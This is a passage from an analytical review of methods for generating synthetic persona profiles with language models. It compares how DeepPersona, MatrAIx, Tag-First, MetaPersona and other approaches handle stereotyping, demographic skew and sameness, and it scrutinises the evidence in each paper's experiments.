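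The researchers also checked the finished records for contradictions using 21 rules, which rejected 239,310 of about 10 billion, or 0.002%. In *PERSONA*, GPT-4 removed about 8.5% of the combinations. The rates aren't directly comparable because the masks had already prevented many contradictions in MatrAIx, but fixed rules also can't reject a profile just for seeming odd, as a language model might.

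A later step may instead make typical people slightly rarer than the graph would. If several sampled records have the same values on 14 chosen attributes, the software treats them as duplicates and keeps only one. This removed about 253 million records, or 2.5% of those sampled. Real people can easily share those 14 attributes and differ in the other 1,276. The most common combinations will have the most duplicates, so they will lose the most records.

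### How a graph can exaggerate or lose correlations

The adjustment itself usually combines several pieces of evidence. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, its formula is

r(v) = ∏ (qₐ(v) / π(v))^λₐ

Each qₐ(v) is the share of people with value v among those who match one parent or one set of parents. The exponent λₐ controls how much that evidence counts. With a single piece of evidence and an exponent of 1, the priors cancel and the formula returns the share from the source.

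Several overlapping pieces of evidence can make the result too extreme. Suppose 20% of all adults garden, compared with 50% of people over 65 and 50% of retired people. Suppose also that these are almost entirely the same people, so that about 50% of retired people over 65 garden. With exponents of 1, the formula counts the same fact twice:

- Gardening: 0.2 × (0.5/0.2)² = 1.25
- Not gardening: 0.8 × (0.5/0.8)² = 0.31

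After rescaling, 80% of retired people over 65 are gardeners, instead of the correct 50%. Age and retirement predict gardening far more strongly than they do among real people, which is stereotyping, even though no language model was involved. Setting both exponents to 0.5 would restore the correct figure. *MatrAIx* gives no rule for choosing the exponents, so the paper doesn't show how common such exaggerations are.

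The graph can also lose correlations. Its 1,308 nodes include 18 hidden factors, such as financial security, which the software samples first to coordinate related attributes and then leaves out of the profile. Its 6,999 arrows connect fewer than 1% of all possible pairs of nodes. Two attributes without an arrow between them can still be correlated through a shared parent, but any further correlation is lost. For example, if people who bake are more likely to knit even after accounting for age, gender and any other parents, the profiles won't reflect that.

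These gaps are partly deliberate. The researchers added arrows where a dataset reports one attribute broken down by another, and no dataset covers all 1,290 attributes. They also had a language model suggest connections they might have missed, then accepted or rejected each one by hand. The model's stereotypes could influence the graph through these suggestions, but only if a person approved them.

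### Fixing the tags before any text

Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues designed their tool to test whether other AI systems treat people differently. The user writes a configuration file that lists attributes, their possible values and the probability of each value. For race, the file might specify an 80% chance of a single race and a 20% chance of two, one for each parent. Software then draws a set of tags for each person. One set in *Tag-First* describes a conservative, heterosexual 22-year-old Hispanic woman who was born in Spain, lives in Africa, studied psychology, works as a research assistant and sails.

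A language model does its part only after this draw:

1. It checks the tags for contradictions and "highly improbable combinations," and the tool discards any person with a problem.
2. It writes a description from the remaining tags, under instructions to add no new facts.
3. It checks whether the description states, implies or omits each tag. The tool discards the person unless the text conveys at least 90% of the tags.

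The example has 14 tags, so its description could omit only one. This limit also helps bring out identities that writers tend to leave unmentioned. Every set includes a tag for race, so the model has to convey a White man's race nearly as often as an Asian woman's.

The model still determines the wording, and Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues found that it used somewhat different adjectives for women and men. The tool keeps the tags, so researchers can detect such differences without guessing each person's gender or race from the text.

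A model can also influence the values by helping to write the configuration file. Writing this file is laborious, so the tool offers an assistant that suggests attributes and probabilities for the user to accept or correct. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the three main religions in Spain and their probabilities, and the model supplies the figures. This is better than letting the model choose a religion for each person, because the user can compare three percentages with a survey. But if the user doesn't check them, the profiles will follow the model's estimates even where those are wrong.

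### What remains for the model to decide

The three designs leave different decisions to a language model:

| Decision | DeepPersona | MatrAIx (sampled profiles) | Tag-First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which attributes exist | The model, under 12 human-written categories | The researchers | The user, with a model's suggestions if wanted |
| Which ones a profile has | A random procedure | All 1,290 | The configuration file |
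| Age, gender, place and occupation | Tables | The graph | The configuration file |
| Other values | The model | The graph | The configuration file, subject to the model's plausibility check |
| Final text or behavior | The model | The model | The model |

No design controls the last row, so a model that plays even a perfectly sampled profile can still exaggerate one of its labels.

### Independent draws and learned correlations

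The tag-first tool's configuration file gives each attribute its own probabilities, and the paper describes no way to make one attribute depend on another. The tool therefore draws each attribute independently, although the plausibility check removes some combinations.

Sampling attributes independently is useful in a test for bias. Suppose a company wants to know whether its hiring software penalizes women. If most of the nurses in the test profiles are women and most of the engineers are men, a lower average score for women could reflect their occupations. Making gender independent of occupation rules out that explanation, and randomized experiments use the same principle.

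Drawing each attribute independently can produce combinations that don't occur in the population the profiles should represent. Suppose a town has 100 adults, of whom 20 are over 65, and the only retired people are 18 of those 20. If software draws age and retirement separately, a set of 100 profiles will have, on average, 3.6 retired people over 65 and 14.4 younger retired people.

Deleting the impossible people afterward leaves only possible profiles but badly distorts the marginal distribution. If a filter removes all 14.4 of them, the remaining 85.6 profiles include only 3.6 retired people, or 4%, when the correct share is 18%. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues write that their tags strictly follow the user's probabilities, but this holds only before the plausibility check, and they don't report how many people the check removed.

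A model that checks for improbable people can also bring back the stereotypes that the independent draws avoided. Suppose half of the mechanics are women, and the model rejects 40% of the female mechanics but only 10% of the male ones. Women's share of the remaining mechanics falls from 50% to 40%, so gender now helps predict occupation even though the model didn't assign the occupations.

The alternative is to give attributes realistic correlations, which can come from data or from a language model. Correlations from data have sources that people can check. If the profiles include too many male engineers, someone can find the table that links gender to occupation and correct its numbers. Real correlations may reflect discrimination, so whether to include them depends on what the profiles are for.

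Data from one population can mislead about another, though. The sources for *MatrAIx* include worldwide figures from the United Nations and the World Bank, and American surveys of consumer spending and time use. A link between age and leisure found in the American data would be false of many people in Vietnam. Including region among an attribute's parents would help only where regional data exist, so profiles of people from the least-studied populations are the most likely to be based on correlations from other populations.

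DeepPersona relies on the model for nearly all of its correlations. The main advantage is that a model can connect any two attributes, including pairs that no survey has covered. For example, it can produce a coherent-sounding link between coping mechanisms and favorite music. It has also learned many true connections, such as the one between nursing and night shifts. But its output doesn't show which connections are true and which are clichés, and human data to check them against may not exist for the attributes that only a model could fill.

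### Whose conversations and whose categories

Sampling can select only attributes in the taxonomy, so the people and texts behind the taxonomy influence every profile. *DeepPersona* describes its tree as the product of "thousands of real user-ChatGPT conversations," which is true of the 3,000 source dialogues from the Puffin dataset. The other 61,000 come from two datasets of artificial conversations.

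The larger of the two, which supplied 60,000 samples, comes from *Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants* (Mok, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,500 invented users, each with 25 traits or preferences on topics such as sports, music and fashion, plus a short profile and ten calendar entries. GPT-4o wrote the profiles by expanding on people from PersonaHub, then wrote the conversations in which the users reveal all this information. The remaining 1,000 dialogues come from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), a benchmark whose conversations are also constructed, each with a randomly assigned profile and a preference chosen in advance.

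The project page for *DeepPersona* describes an earlier version of the taxonomy that used only the 3,000 real dialogues, which yielded 1,224 suitable question-and-answer pairs. The final version has 62,224 pairs, exactly 61,000 more, which suggests that all of the artificial samples passed the filter. If so, about 98% of the pairs behind the taxonomy come from conversations between a model and fictional people.

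This is an awkward origin for a tree meant to widen the range of people a model describes. Part of it even comes from PersonaHub, the collection whose profiles *DeepPersona* criticizes as brief and sparse. The effect on the tree may be smaller than one would expect from the 98% figure, since the early version already had 4,676 nodes, more than half as many as the final one. Artificial users can also supply good attributes, such as food preference. Rare attributes are the bigger concern, because the tree is supposed to add them and model-written conversations are least likely to contain them.

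The real conversations have limits too. They exclude people who never use chatbots, and people who do mostly mention what is relevant to their question. The filter then kept only questions for which knowing the user would improve the answer. That criterion suits building a personal assistant, one of the paper's aims, but a survey researcher might need facts that no chatbot user has a reason to disclose. The 12 top categories also reflect a point of view. Media consumption has its own category, while money and housing can appear only under other headings.

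*MatrAIx* takes many of its attributes and answer scales from censuses, labor statistics and surveys of values. The researchers call the overall arrangement their own design choice and publish the full list so that others can regroup it. The list suits their purpose of testing software. Of the 1,290 attributes, 110 concern programming and software development, including how people comment their code. A dairy farmer's sampled profile has all 110. By comparison, 25 attributes concern physical health, and the family category has only one, household size, although a separate category covers life events.

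Of the roughly one million profiles that the project has released, only 400,000 come from the graph. The other 599,847 come from records of real people, including 323,438 Wikipedia biographies, 113,120 responses to a survey of software developers and 97,915 Amazon review histories. To offset skews such as Wikipedia's focus on notable people, the researchers chose the profiles sampled from the graph so that the whole set would roughly match the world's marginal distributions of age, region, gender identity and urban or rural residence. They did not adjust the distributions of other attributes.

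Language models extracted the attributes from the biographies, the reviews and a small third source, which together make up 42% of the release. The models had to find support in the text and could leave an attribute blank, so they had much less freedom than a model inventing a person. But they still inferred people's personalities from their Amazon purchase histories.

Users of the tag-first tool are responsible for its categories, although the paper's examples will probably influence many of them. The paper's sample list of races is White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American and Pacific Islander. These American categories fit poorly with the German and Italian residents that another sample list would generate. For example, a Turkish German would have to be classified as White or Asian. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that their tool emphasizes mainstream demographic categories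 and may miss how social categories overlap.

If a group isn't on a fixed list of values, such as the lists in MatrAIx, it can never appear, however many profiles the software draws. DeepPersona lets the model write most values as free text, so it could describe someone as Turkish German, but it could also give every Turkish German the same stereotypical detail, such as a kebab shop.

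## Experiments on whether taxonomy-based sampling reduces stereotyping

A direct test of whether taxonomy-based sampling reduces stereotyping would have one model write two sets of profiles of equal length, choosing the attributes itself in one set and taking them from a taxonomy in the other. Researchers would then check which set comes closer to real people in how strongly gender, country and other group labels predict the remaining attributes. The published experiments on DeepPersona and MatrAIx don't make this comparison. They measure related things, such as how distinctive a single profile seems or how closely simulated survey answers match real answers from a country. Other studies test one part of the method, and one of them compares a few links between attributes with real data.

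### Distinctive profiles

*DeepPersona* bases its claim to reduce stereotype bias on GPT-4o's uniqueness scores. The table lists them with the number of attributes GPT-4o found and its rating, also from 1 to 5, of how useful each profile would be for personal advice:

| Collection | Attributes found per profile | Uniqueness | Usefulness for personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaHub | 4.0 | 2.50 | 3.60 |
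| OpenCharacter | 38.5 | 2.86 | 4.78 |
| DeepPersona | 50.9 | 4.12 | 5.00 |

None of these figures measures an association between a group and a trait, and the researchers didn't match the profiles for length. Length may not fully explain the differences in uniqueness scores, though. OpenCharacter has almost ten times as many attributes as PersonaHub but scores only 0.36 points higher on uniqueness, while DeepPersona has a third more attributes than OpenCharacter and scores 1.26 points higher.

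Part of that last increase may come from the wording of the prompts. DeepPersona's prompt for inferring hobbies encourages "non-traditional, controversial, or unexpected" ones and mentions smoking, drinking and marijuana. Its prompt for life stories includes an instruction not to avoid controversial experiences. Such instructions would make profiles more distinctive even without a taxonomy.

### Survey answers in six countries

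The World Values Survey test provides better evidence because it uses real people's answers. *DeepPersona* generated profiles for people in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. A model playing these people answered six questions, on respect for authority, happiness, trust, abortion, petitions and national pride. The paper compared 100 simulated responses per country with the real ones, and did the same for OpenCharacter profiles and for "cultural prompting," which asks the model to answer as someone from the country without giving it a detailed profile.

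The paper reports results by country. Averaging them gives the following distances from the real answers, where lower is better:

| Measure | Cultural prompting | OpenCharacter | DeepPersona | DeepPersona compared with OpenCharacter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 13% lower |
| Wasserstein | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 13% lower |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 2% lower |
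| Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 32% lower |

The abstract reports a 31.7% smaller gap, which appears to be the reduction in Wasserstein distance relative to cultural prompting, the weakest of the three methods. Compared with OpenCharacter, DeepPersona mainly brings the average answer closer to the real average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares how people divide among the answer options, hardly changes.

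The method in *DeepPersona* wins 19 of the 24 comparisons in the paper's table, although the paper claims that it wins in every country and on every measure. OpenCharacter has the lower Wasserstein distance in Australia (0.670 against 0.706) and the lower Jensen-Shannon divergence in Germany, India and the United States. In Kenya, cultural prompting has a slightly smaller mean difference than either method. Some of DeepPersona's wins are tiny, such as 0.344 against 0.351 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic in India. The paper gives no margins of error, and with 100 responses a gap of that size could easily be chance.

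The results by country are more encouraging. DeepPersona's Wasserstein distance is 29% lower than OpenCharacter's in Argentina, 22% lower in Kenya and 14% lower in India, but only 4% to 5% lower in Germany and the United States. A false national stereotype, such as the belief that all Kenyans are intensely patriotic, would move simulated answers further from real ones. The lower distances are therefore some evidence that DeepPersona's profiles rely less on national stereotypes in the countries where models are most likely to use them.

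The test pools everyone's answers, so it can't detect stereotypes about groups within a country. Opposite errors about women and men, for example, could cancel out.

DeepPersona's advantage over OpenCharacter also depends on the model. The researchers repeated the German test with four models and describe the method as "genuinely model-agnostic." The GPT-4o-mini results are identical to those in the main German test, so they add no new evidence. With the other three models, DeepPersona beat OpenCharacter on 6 of 12 measures: three of four with GPT-4.1, two with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only one with DeepSeek-V3.

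### The personality test

*DeepPersona* also compares simulated and real answers to a test of the "Big Five" personality traits in Argentina, Australia and India. In each country, DeepPersona does best on three of the four measures, but OpenCharacter does better than DeepPersona on the fourth, the mean difference from the human data (0.47 versus 0.75 in Argentina, 0.58 versus 0.76 in Australia and 0.46 versus 0.75 in India).

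This affects one of the paper's main claims, that DeepPersona's simulated citizens come 17% closer to real personality scores. The 17% figure compares mean differences for DeepPersona and cultural prompting. By the same calculation, OpenCharacter comes about 45% closer than cultural prompting.

The results for Argentina and India are almost identical. All four figures for DeepPersona are the same in both countries to three decimal places, as are all four for cultural prompting, and the figures for OpenCharacter differ by at most 0.002. Real answers from two countries would be very unlikely to match this closely. A mistake is more likely, such as using one country's data twice, in which case the test covers only two countries. The paper also reports an "average improvement" of 0.215 over OpenCharacter on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, but this is the sum of the three countries' improvements.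 The average is 0.072.

### Removing parts of DeepPersona

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. One ablation in the appendix to *DeepPersona* seems ideal for testing the taxonomy, since it replaces the taxonomy's attributes with ones that a language model suggests. Two others drop the anchor attributes and generate the whole profile in one go.

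All three ablations, however, measure how well a chatbot can tailor advice to the person. The researchers gave a model each profile with requests such as planning a two-week vacation or preventing burnout, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. One criterion, "diversity of suggestions," refers to the variety of the advice rather than the profiles. None of the ablations measures stereotyping or tests the two steps that *DeepPersona* presents as safeguards against it, which are drawing ages and occupations from tables and sampling near, middle and far attributes.

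Even as evidence about advice, the ablations are hard to interpret. These are the averages over the ten criteria:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Whole profile in one step | 3.88 |
| No anchor attributes | 4.00 |
| Attributes suggested by a model | 3.89 |
| Full method, as listed in the ablations | 4.41 |
| Full method, as listed elsewhere for GPT-4.1-mini | 3.90 |

According to their captions, the ablations used GPT-4.1-mini to write the advice. But the scores listed there for the full method are identical to another table's scores for the larger GPT-4.1. If the captions are right about the other versions, the fair comparison is 3.90 against 3.89, and the taxonomy made no difference. If GPT-4.1 wrote all the advice, the taxonomy helped considerably. The appendix doesn't show which is true. It also lists identical scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all ten criteria, so a copying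 error is plausible.

Human raters preferred advice based on DeepPersona's profiles to advice based on profiles from PersonaHub and OpenCharacter. DeepPersona's advice won 81% to 87% of its 69 comparisons on each of four criteria. But its profiles differ from the others in many ways besides the taxonomy, so the taxonomy may not explain the preference. A stereotyped profile can also lead to well-tailored advice, because the chatbot only has to fit its suggestions to whatever the profile contains.

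### Sampled profiles in the hands of different models

In MatrAIx, software draws every value of a sampled profile, so a language model can add stereotypes only when it plays the person. *MatrAIx* tests whether models follow the profiles. The main test covers ten habits of style, such as using emoji, being polite, telling stories and commenting code. For each habit, the researchers took five profiles that had it and five that had its opposite, and ran each one in a survey, a chatbot conversation, a website and an app, for a total of 400 trials.

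Claude Opus 4.8 behaved as the profile required in 366 of 400 trials (91.5%), though it also served as the judge. GPT-5.6-sol, also judged by Opus, did so in 317 (79%) and failed all 20 trials that called for long, rambling answers. In the app, Opus stayed polite for all five profiles that called for rudeness. A sampling procedure can therefore put an unusual trait in a profile, but the model may still act as it normally does.

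These trials test whether a trait in the profile affects behavior, but not whether a group label also affects other traits, such as whether a model makes women more polite than men when their profiles specify the same manners.

*MatrAIx* also reports larger product studies, in which the results depended heavily on the model. Models played about 1,000 simulated people choosing a subscription plan for the note-taking service Notion. The share choosing a paid plan was 23% with Opus 4.8, 76% with GPT-5.5 and 94% with Claude Haiku 4.5. Across 88 questions and other recorded fields, the median agreement between any two models playing the same person was no better than chance. The age bracket each simulated person reported matched their profile all 1,000 times with Haiku, but only about 16% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 17% with Opus, roughly the rate expected from guessing among six brackets. A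 technical fault seems more likely than a failure to understand such a simple fact, but the paper doesn't identify one.

The experiments come closest to measuring stereotyping when they test how strongly profile attributes predict the outcome. In a study of a meal-planning chatbot, none of 82 attributes significantly predicted how likely GPT-5.5's simulated users were to follow the plan, after correction for multiple tests. In a study of a chatbot's honesty, a person's level of trust predicted whether they would keep using it (Cramér's V between 0.23 and 0.36), and the four trust groups came out in the same order for all three models.

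Neither result shows whether the links are too weak or too strong, because there are no answers from real people to compare them with. In a study of a candy price increase, the cost-conscious shoppers simulated by Opus hesitated less often than those who prefer premium products (18% against 32%), although the difference among the groups wasn't statistically significant. The researchers advise treating such results as hypotheses to check with people.

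### Breaking the link between country and occupation

A smaller intervention addresses only stereotypes about which jobs people from different places hold. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a collection of 743,010 profiles for making chatbot training data more varied. In early versions, the most common Swiss occupations were watchmaker and software engineer, and people in Eastern Europe and Asia too often worked in agriculture. The researchers then drew each person's occupation from a list of 575, independently of where the person comes from.

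Drawing attributes independently removes this stereotype by design, but it also gives every country the same expected share of farmers, even though the real shares differ widely.

Doan and colleagues don't report how strong the link was before and after the change. They report that a language model acting as judge found more than trivial stereotyping in only 0.2% of profiles, but they give no such figure for the early versions, so the result can't show an improvement. The judge also read each profile individually, so it couldn't have noticed whether the whole set contained too many Swiss watchmakers.

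The profiles still link other attributes. The researchers match each person's digital skills to the sector they work in, and the model then bases the person's writing style on their age, education, digital skills and native language. A farmer from any country might therefore write like a stereotypical farmer.

### Choosing attributes from research

DeepPersona's taxonomy comes from chatbot conversations, most of them artificial, while *MetaPersona* draws on social science. Its researchers had GPT-5.2 read the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies of people and record which variables each study linked. Given a survey topic, the system finds the 20 most relevant studies and selects the three psychological attributes with the most links to demographics and to the survey outcome. For belief in fake news, one of these is cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a first intuition before acting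 on it. A statistical model then draws each person's values for the three attributes according to their demographics.

GPT-5.2 still contributed much of the information. Most abstracts report whether a link is positive or negative but not how strong it is, so the model usually supplied the strength. It also estimated the overall shape of each attribute's distribution.

The researchers compared this method with one in which a language model picks three attributes and assigns their values itself. They also tested two simpler methods, one that gave the answering model only demographics and one that added an invented life story. All the profiles had the demographics of real survey respondents, so the researchers could compare the model's answers with each person's actual answers. The topics were recognizing fake headlines, views on income redistribution and software developers' attitudes to AI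 tools.

Across all accuracy measures and three answering models, the research-based attributes did better than the model's own choices in 34 of 39 comparisons: all 15 on fake headlines, 11 of 12 on AI tools and 8 of 12 on redistribution. Since both the attributes and the way of assigning values differed, *MetaPersona* can't show which of the two helped.

MetaPersona made one surprisingly large gain on AI tools. Its agreement with individual developers was between 0.31 and 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the other methods reached at most 0.09. Values drawn at random based on someone's demographics can't contain anything about that person beyond the demographics, so the gain would have to come from using the demographics much better or from some other information in the profiles.

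*MetaPersona* also comes closer to measuring stereotyping than the other studies do. It takes one link per topic and compares that link's correlation in the simulated answers with its correlation among real people. The ranges below cover the three models that generated the answers.

| Link | Real people | Demographics only | Life story | Model's choice of attributes | MetaPersona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
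| Developers' seniority and attitude to AI tools | 0.04 | 0.13 to 0.58 | 0.11 to 0.60 | 0.18 to 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Education and support for redistribution | 0.04 | 0.11 to 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Cognitive reflection and recognizing fake headlines | 0.31 | Not applicable | Not applicable | −0.17 to 0.42 | −0.02 to 0.29 |

The first row is the best evidence in these experiments that better attributes reduce stereotyping. Among real developers, seniority barely predicts attitudes to AI tools, but the other methods made it a moderate or strong predictor with two of the three models. MetaPersona removed most of that exaggeration.

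The second row is less favorable to MetaPersona. Every method exaggerated the effect of education, and with each model at least one simpler method came closer to the real figure. The link in the third row is real, but it almost vanished from MetaPersona's results with two of the three models.

This suggests another explanation for the success with seniority. Additional attributes give the answering model more to respond to, which could weaken every link between a demographic label and an answer, whether or not the link exists among real people. Testing many links per topic, some strong among real people and some weak, would show whether MetaPersona corrects exaggerated links or weakens all links.

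### People who are unusual for their group

DeepPersona's far attributes and PersonaFactory's independent draws both tend to produce unexpected combinations of attributes. An earlier paper, *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024), tested how models portray such people. Each profile consisted only of a demographic label and an opinion. The opinion was either typical of the group in American polls or atypical, such as a liberal's support for more military spending. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2, wrote statements from each person's point of view.

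Liu and colleagues measured caricature by using embeddings to check whether a statement was closer to generic text about the group or to generic text about the opinion. The average caricature score was 22% lower for people with unusual opinions than for people with typical ones (0.114 compared with 0.146). Their statements were also slightly less varied, with a mean cosine distance between statements about 3% lower (0.416 compared with 0.431).

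Some of the reduction comes from the comparison itself, because a liberal who argues for a typically liberal policy will sound like a typical liberal even if the model isn't stereotyping. The averages also include only statements that supported the assigned opinion. Models wrote such statements 88% of the time for people with typical opinions and 78% of the time for those with unusual ones. For political profiles, the figures were 92.5% and 75.9%. In some of the failures, the model gave the person the group's usual opinion instead, which is stereotyping that the caricature score leaves out.

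In the polls that Liu and colleagues used, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten opinions most typical of the other side, so a realistic set of profiles needs many such people. Sampling can supply them. The newer models that Sun and colleagues tested also made fewer stereotyped assumptions about users who defied expectations, so the reduction in caricature probably isn't limited to models from 2023. It would take a new test to find out whether current models still override unusual opinions as often.

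### More attributes and more variety

Adding attributes can increase variety by adding stereotypes. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite test questions as different people might phrase them, without changing the content. They took 100 short profiles from PersonaHub and made 12 versions of each, each with one added fact about the person's native language, gender or sexual identity, education or age. Ten models then answered the rewritten questions. Since the content stayed the same, differences in accuracy indirectly measure differences in writing style.

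Adding different facts to one profile changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points, while accuracy varied by 9 points across the 100 original profiles. So a few demographic attributes affected the writing more than many new occupations and interests did.

But the rewritten questions may not resemble how these groups write. Truong and colleagues identified 14 profiles whose questions consistently led to poor answers on all three tests. Nine of these profiles described people who had not finished high school, and four described elderly people. Questions from the profiles with the worst results had simpler sentences and more expressions of uncertainty. The researchers caution that such styles reflect the models' assumptions about groups, and they had no human writing for comparison. If a model makes everyone without a high school diploma sound hesitant, adding education to the profiles makes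 the whole set both more varied and more stereotyped.

Greater detail doesn't always make profiles more distinct, either. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) measured the distances between profiles inside language models. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance was 5.25 between detailed Nemotron profiles and 14.38 between profiles that gave only age and gender. Further tests indicated that long prompts and differences in wording don't fully explain the effect. Distances inside a model aren't a direct measure of how differently it will answer as two people, but the result counts against the assumption that 200 attributes must make people less alike than two would. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that more model-written detail made simulated elections less accurate.

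### Claims and evidence

| Claim | What the researchers measured | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive profiles have less stereotype bias (*DeepPersona*) | GPT-4o's ratings of single profiles | The profiles seem more distinctive; stereotyping remains unmeasured |
| Deeper profiles match national opinion better (*DeepPersona*) | Distance from real survey answers in six countries | More accurate national averages than OpenCharacter's, and perhaps weaker national stereotypes |
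| Taxonomy attributes are better than a model's suggestions (*DeepPersona*) | Quality of personal advice | Unclear, because the listed scores conflict |
| Models act according to sampled profiles (*MatrAIx*) | 400 checks of style, and product choices by three models | Most style traits carry over, but the choices depend heavily on the model |
| Independent occupations suppress stereotypes (Doan and colleagues) | A model's ratings of single profiles | The draws remove one stereotype by design, along with real differences between countries |
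| Attributes from research preserve real relationships (*MetaPersona*) | One correlation on each of three topics | Much less exaggeration on one topic, little change on another, and a real link mostly lost with two models |
| Models caricature unusual people less (Liu and colleagues) | Similarity of statements to generic text about the group | Less caricature when the model keeps the assigned opinion, with slightly less variety |
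| Demographic attributes add variety (Truong and colleagues) | Accuracy on rewritten test questions | More varied writing, possibly because of stereotypes |

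## Experiments with other remedies

Taxonomy-based sampling is meant to improve profiles by controlling which attributes they contain. Researchers have also tried changing the program that generates a set of profiles, the way the prompt identifies a person's group, or the material given to the model before it writes. These changes target sameness and stereotyping but do little about demographic skew, which is hard to correct without data on the population.

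### Evolving a program that writes varied people

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to improve a Persona Generator, their name for a program that writes profiles. The program takes a description of a setting, the traits on which people should differ, and the number of people wanted.

The program works in two stages. First, a language model sketches the people one after another, giving each a rough position on every trait. In one early version, software instead picked evenly spread positions and the model put them into words. In the second stage, the model expands the sketches into full profiles, which it can do all at the same time because the first stage has already set how the people differ.

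To improve the program, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite code and keeps the best results. They started with three versions and ran 500 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the code, following suggestions such as asking for people with internal contradictions or replacing childhood memories with core beliefs. Each new program wrote 25 profiles per questionnaire. A smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, answered the questions as the people in those profiles, and software scored how well the answers filled the trait space.

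Ten groups of programs evolved separately, and each group kept its best program on each of six measures of spread. About every 100 rounds, copies from the most successful groups replaced the least successful ones. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma, but the finished program takes little compute to run.

The questionnaires covered 50 settings, ranging from American conspiracy theories to Viking warriors' beliefs about Valhalla. The researchers kept ten out of the search for a final test. On those ten, profiles from the best program covered 82% of the trait space, compared with 73% for a random sample from Nemotron-Personas and 65% for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote when asked to make the original more diverse. The comparison with Nemotron favors the evolved program, which is given the setting and the traits, while Nemotron's profiles describe present-day Americans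 and don't cover topics such as Valhalla.

### Covering the range of people

Paglieri and colleagues distinguish "support coverage" (including every kind of person who could exist) from "density matching" (including each kind as often as it occurs). Suppose one in 100 users of an app can't read. A random sample of 25 users will include no such person 78% of the time. A set of 25 chosen for support coverage should include one, who will make up 4% of the set despite representing 1% of users. That set is better for finding out whether the app fails for people who can't read, while the random sample is better for estimating how many users like the app.

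The researchers also compared 100 profiles from each method with 1,000 real people's answers to a Big Five personality test:

| Method | Profiles within the human range | Human range covered | Divergence from human frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 98% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Program written by Claude | 100% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 100% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Generated life memories | 100% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
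| Name only | 100% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The evolved program also came closest to the human frequencies, although the search did not optimize for them. This can happen when the profiles from the alternatives are badly clustered. Suppose 10% of people score 1 on a trait, 20% score 2, 40% score 3, 20% score 4 and 10% score 5. If every profile scores 4, the Wasserstein distance from the human scores is 1.2. If the profiles are evenly spread from 1 to 5, the distance is 0.4, even though twice as many profiles as people score at the extremes.

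The paper gives no margins of error for these results, and another of its tables gives reason to doubt the Nemotron scores. On the ten test questionnaires, the mean distance between Nemotron profiles was 2.56 in sets of 25 but 0.90 in sets of 100. The size of a random sample shouldn't affect this average, and no other method had nearly as large a drop. Something else must have changed between the two tests, so the comparison with Nemotron is less reliable than the others.

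Some of the spread in the evolved profiles may also come from their stating scores outright. The program with the best overall results wrote a profile of Elias, a former electrician, who describes his "AGI Threat Appraisal" as "sky-high at 0.91." A model asked whether Elias fears artificial general intelligence (AGI) then only has to translate the number into an answer.

But the variety extended beyond questionnaires. When models role-played a car crash, characters generated by the comparison methods stayed polite and cooperative even though a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. Some of the evolved characters argued until one threatened to call the police. Three language models rated 93% to 99% of 1,000 evolved profiles as realistic.

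This method addresses sameness, and when the setting describes a single group, such as elderly villagers in rural Japan, it directly addresses sameness within that group. The personality test didn't measure stereotyping, because it compared trait scores without breaking them down by group.

The method could even increase stereotyping. In one profile, Elias is afraid because he lost his job to automation. In another, Alfie Bell, a career official from a privileged background, trusts institutions and sees little inequality. Both people are believable, but if the model always finds a background that explains the assigned trait, occupation and class will predict attitudes far too well. Amidei and colleagues saw something similar when they raised one personality score and GPT-4o made most of the people non-binary.

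### Repeating results without matching people

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested whether two-stage generation makes simulated survey respondents more like real ones. They ran the same survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with a new sample of people each time, and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The study has 11,648 observations and 123 variables, according to *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a summary on a research center's blog.

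One experiment compared three ways of generating respondents. Batch generation asks for the whole sample in one prompt. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes this approach as far cheaper and quicker than prompting repeatedly. Iterative generation produces respondents one at a time. The two-stage method creates a diverse set of profiles, then expands it into a larger sample.

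| Source of respondents | Consistency across waves |
|---|---|
| Batch generation | 0.59 |
| Iterative generation | 0.75 |
| Two-stage generation | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

By this measure, results from the two-stage samples were almost as consistent as those from the human samples. The more elaborate methods improved accuracy much less than they improved consistency, and average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in almost all the synthetic conditions.

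High consistency from week to week is not good evidence that a method has reduced sameness, because results would also repeat perfectly if every simulated respondent always gave the same answer. Repeated samples of real people give similar results because they come from the same varied population, but synthetic samples can do so because the model keeps generating the same few people.

Demographics and broad preferences were the most stable results, while product perceptions and relationships between variables were less stable. Stereotyping is a distorted relationship between variables, so a single synthetic sample is a poor basis for judging whether a method reduces it.

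### Names and temperature

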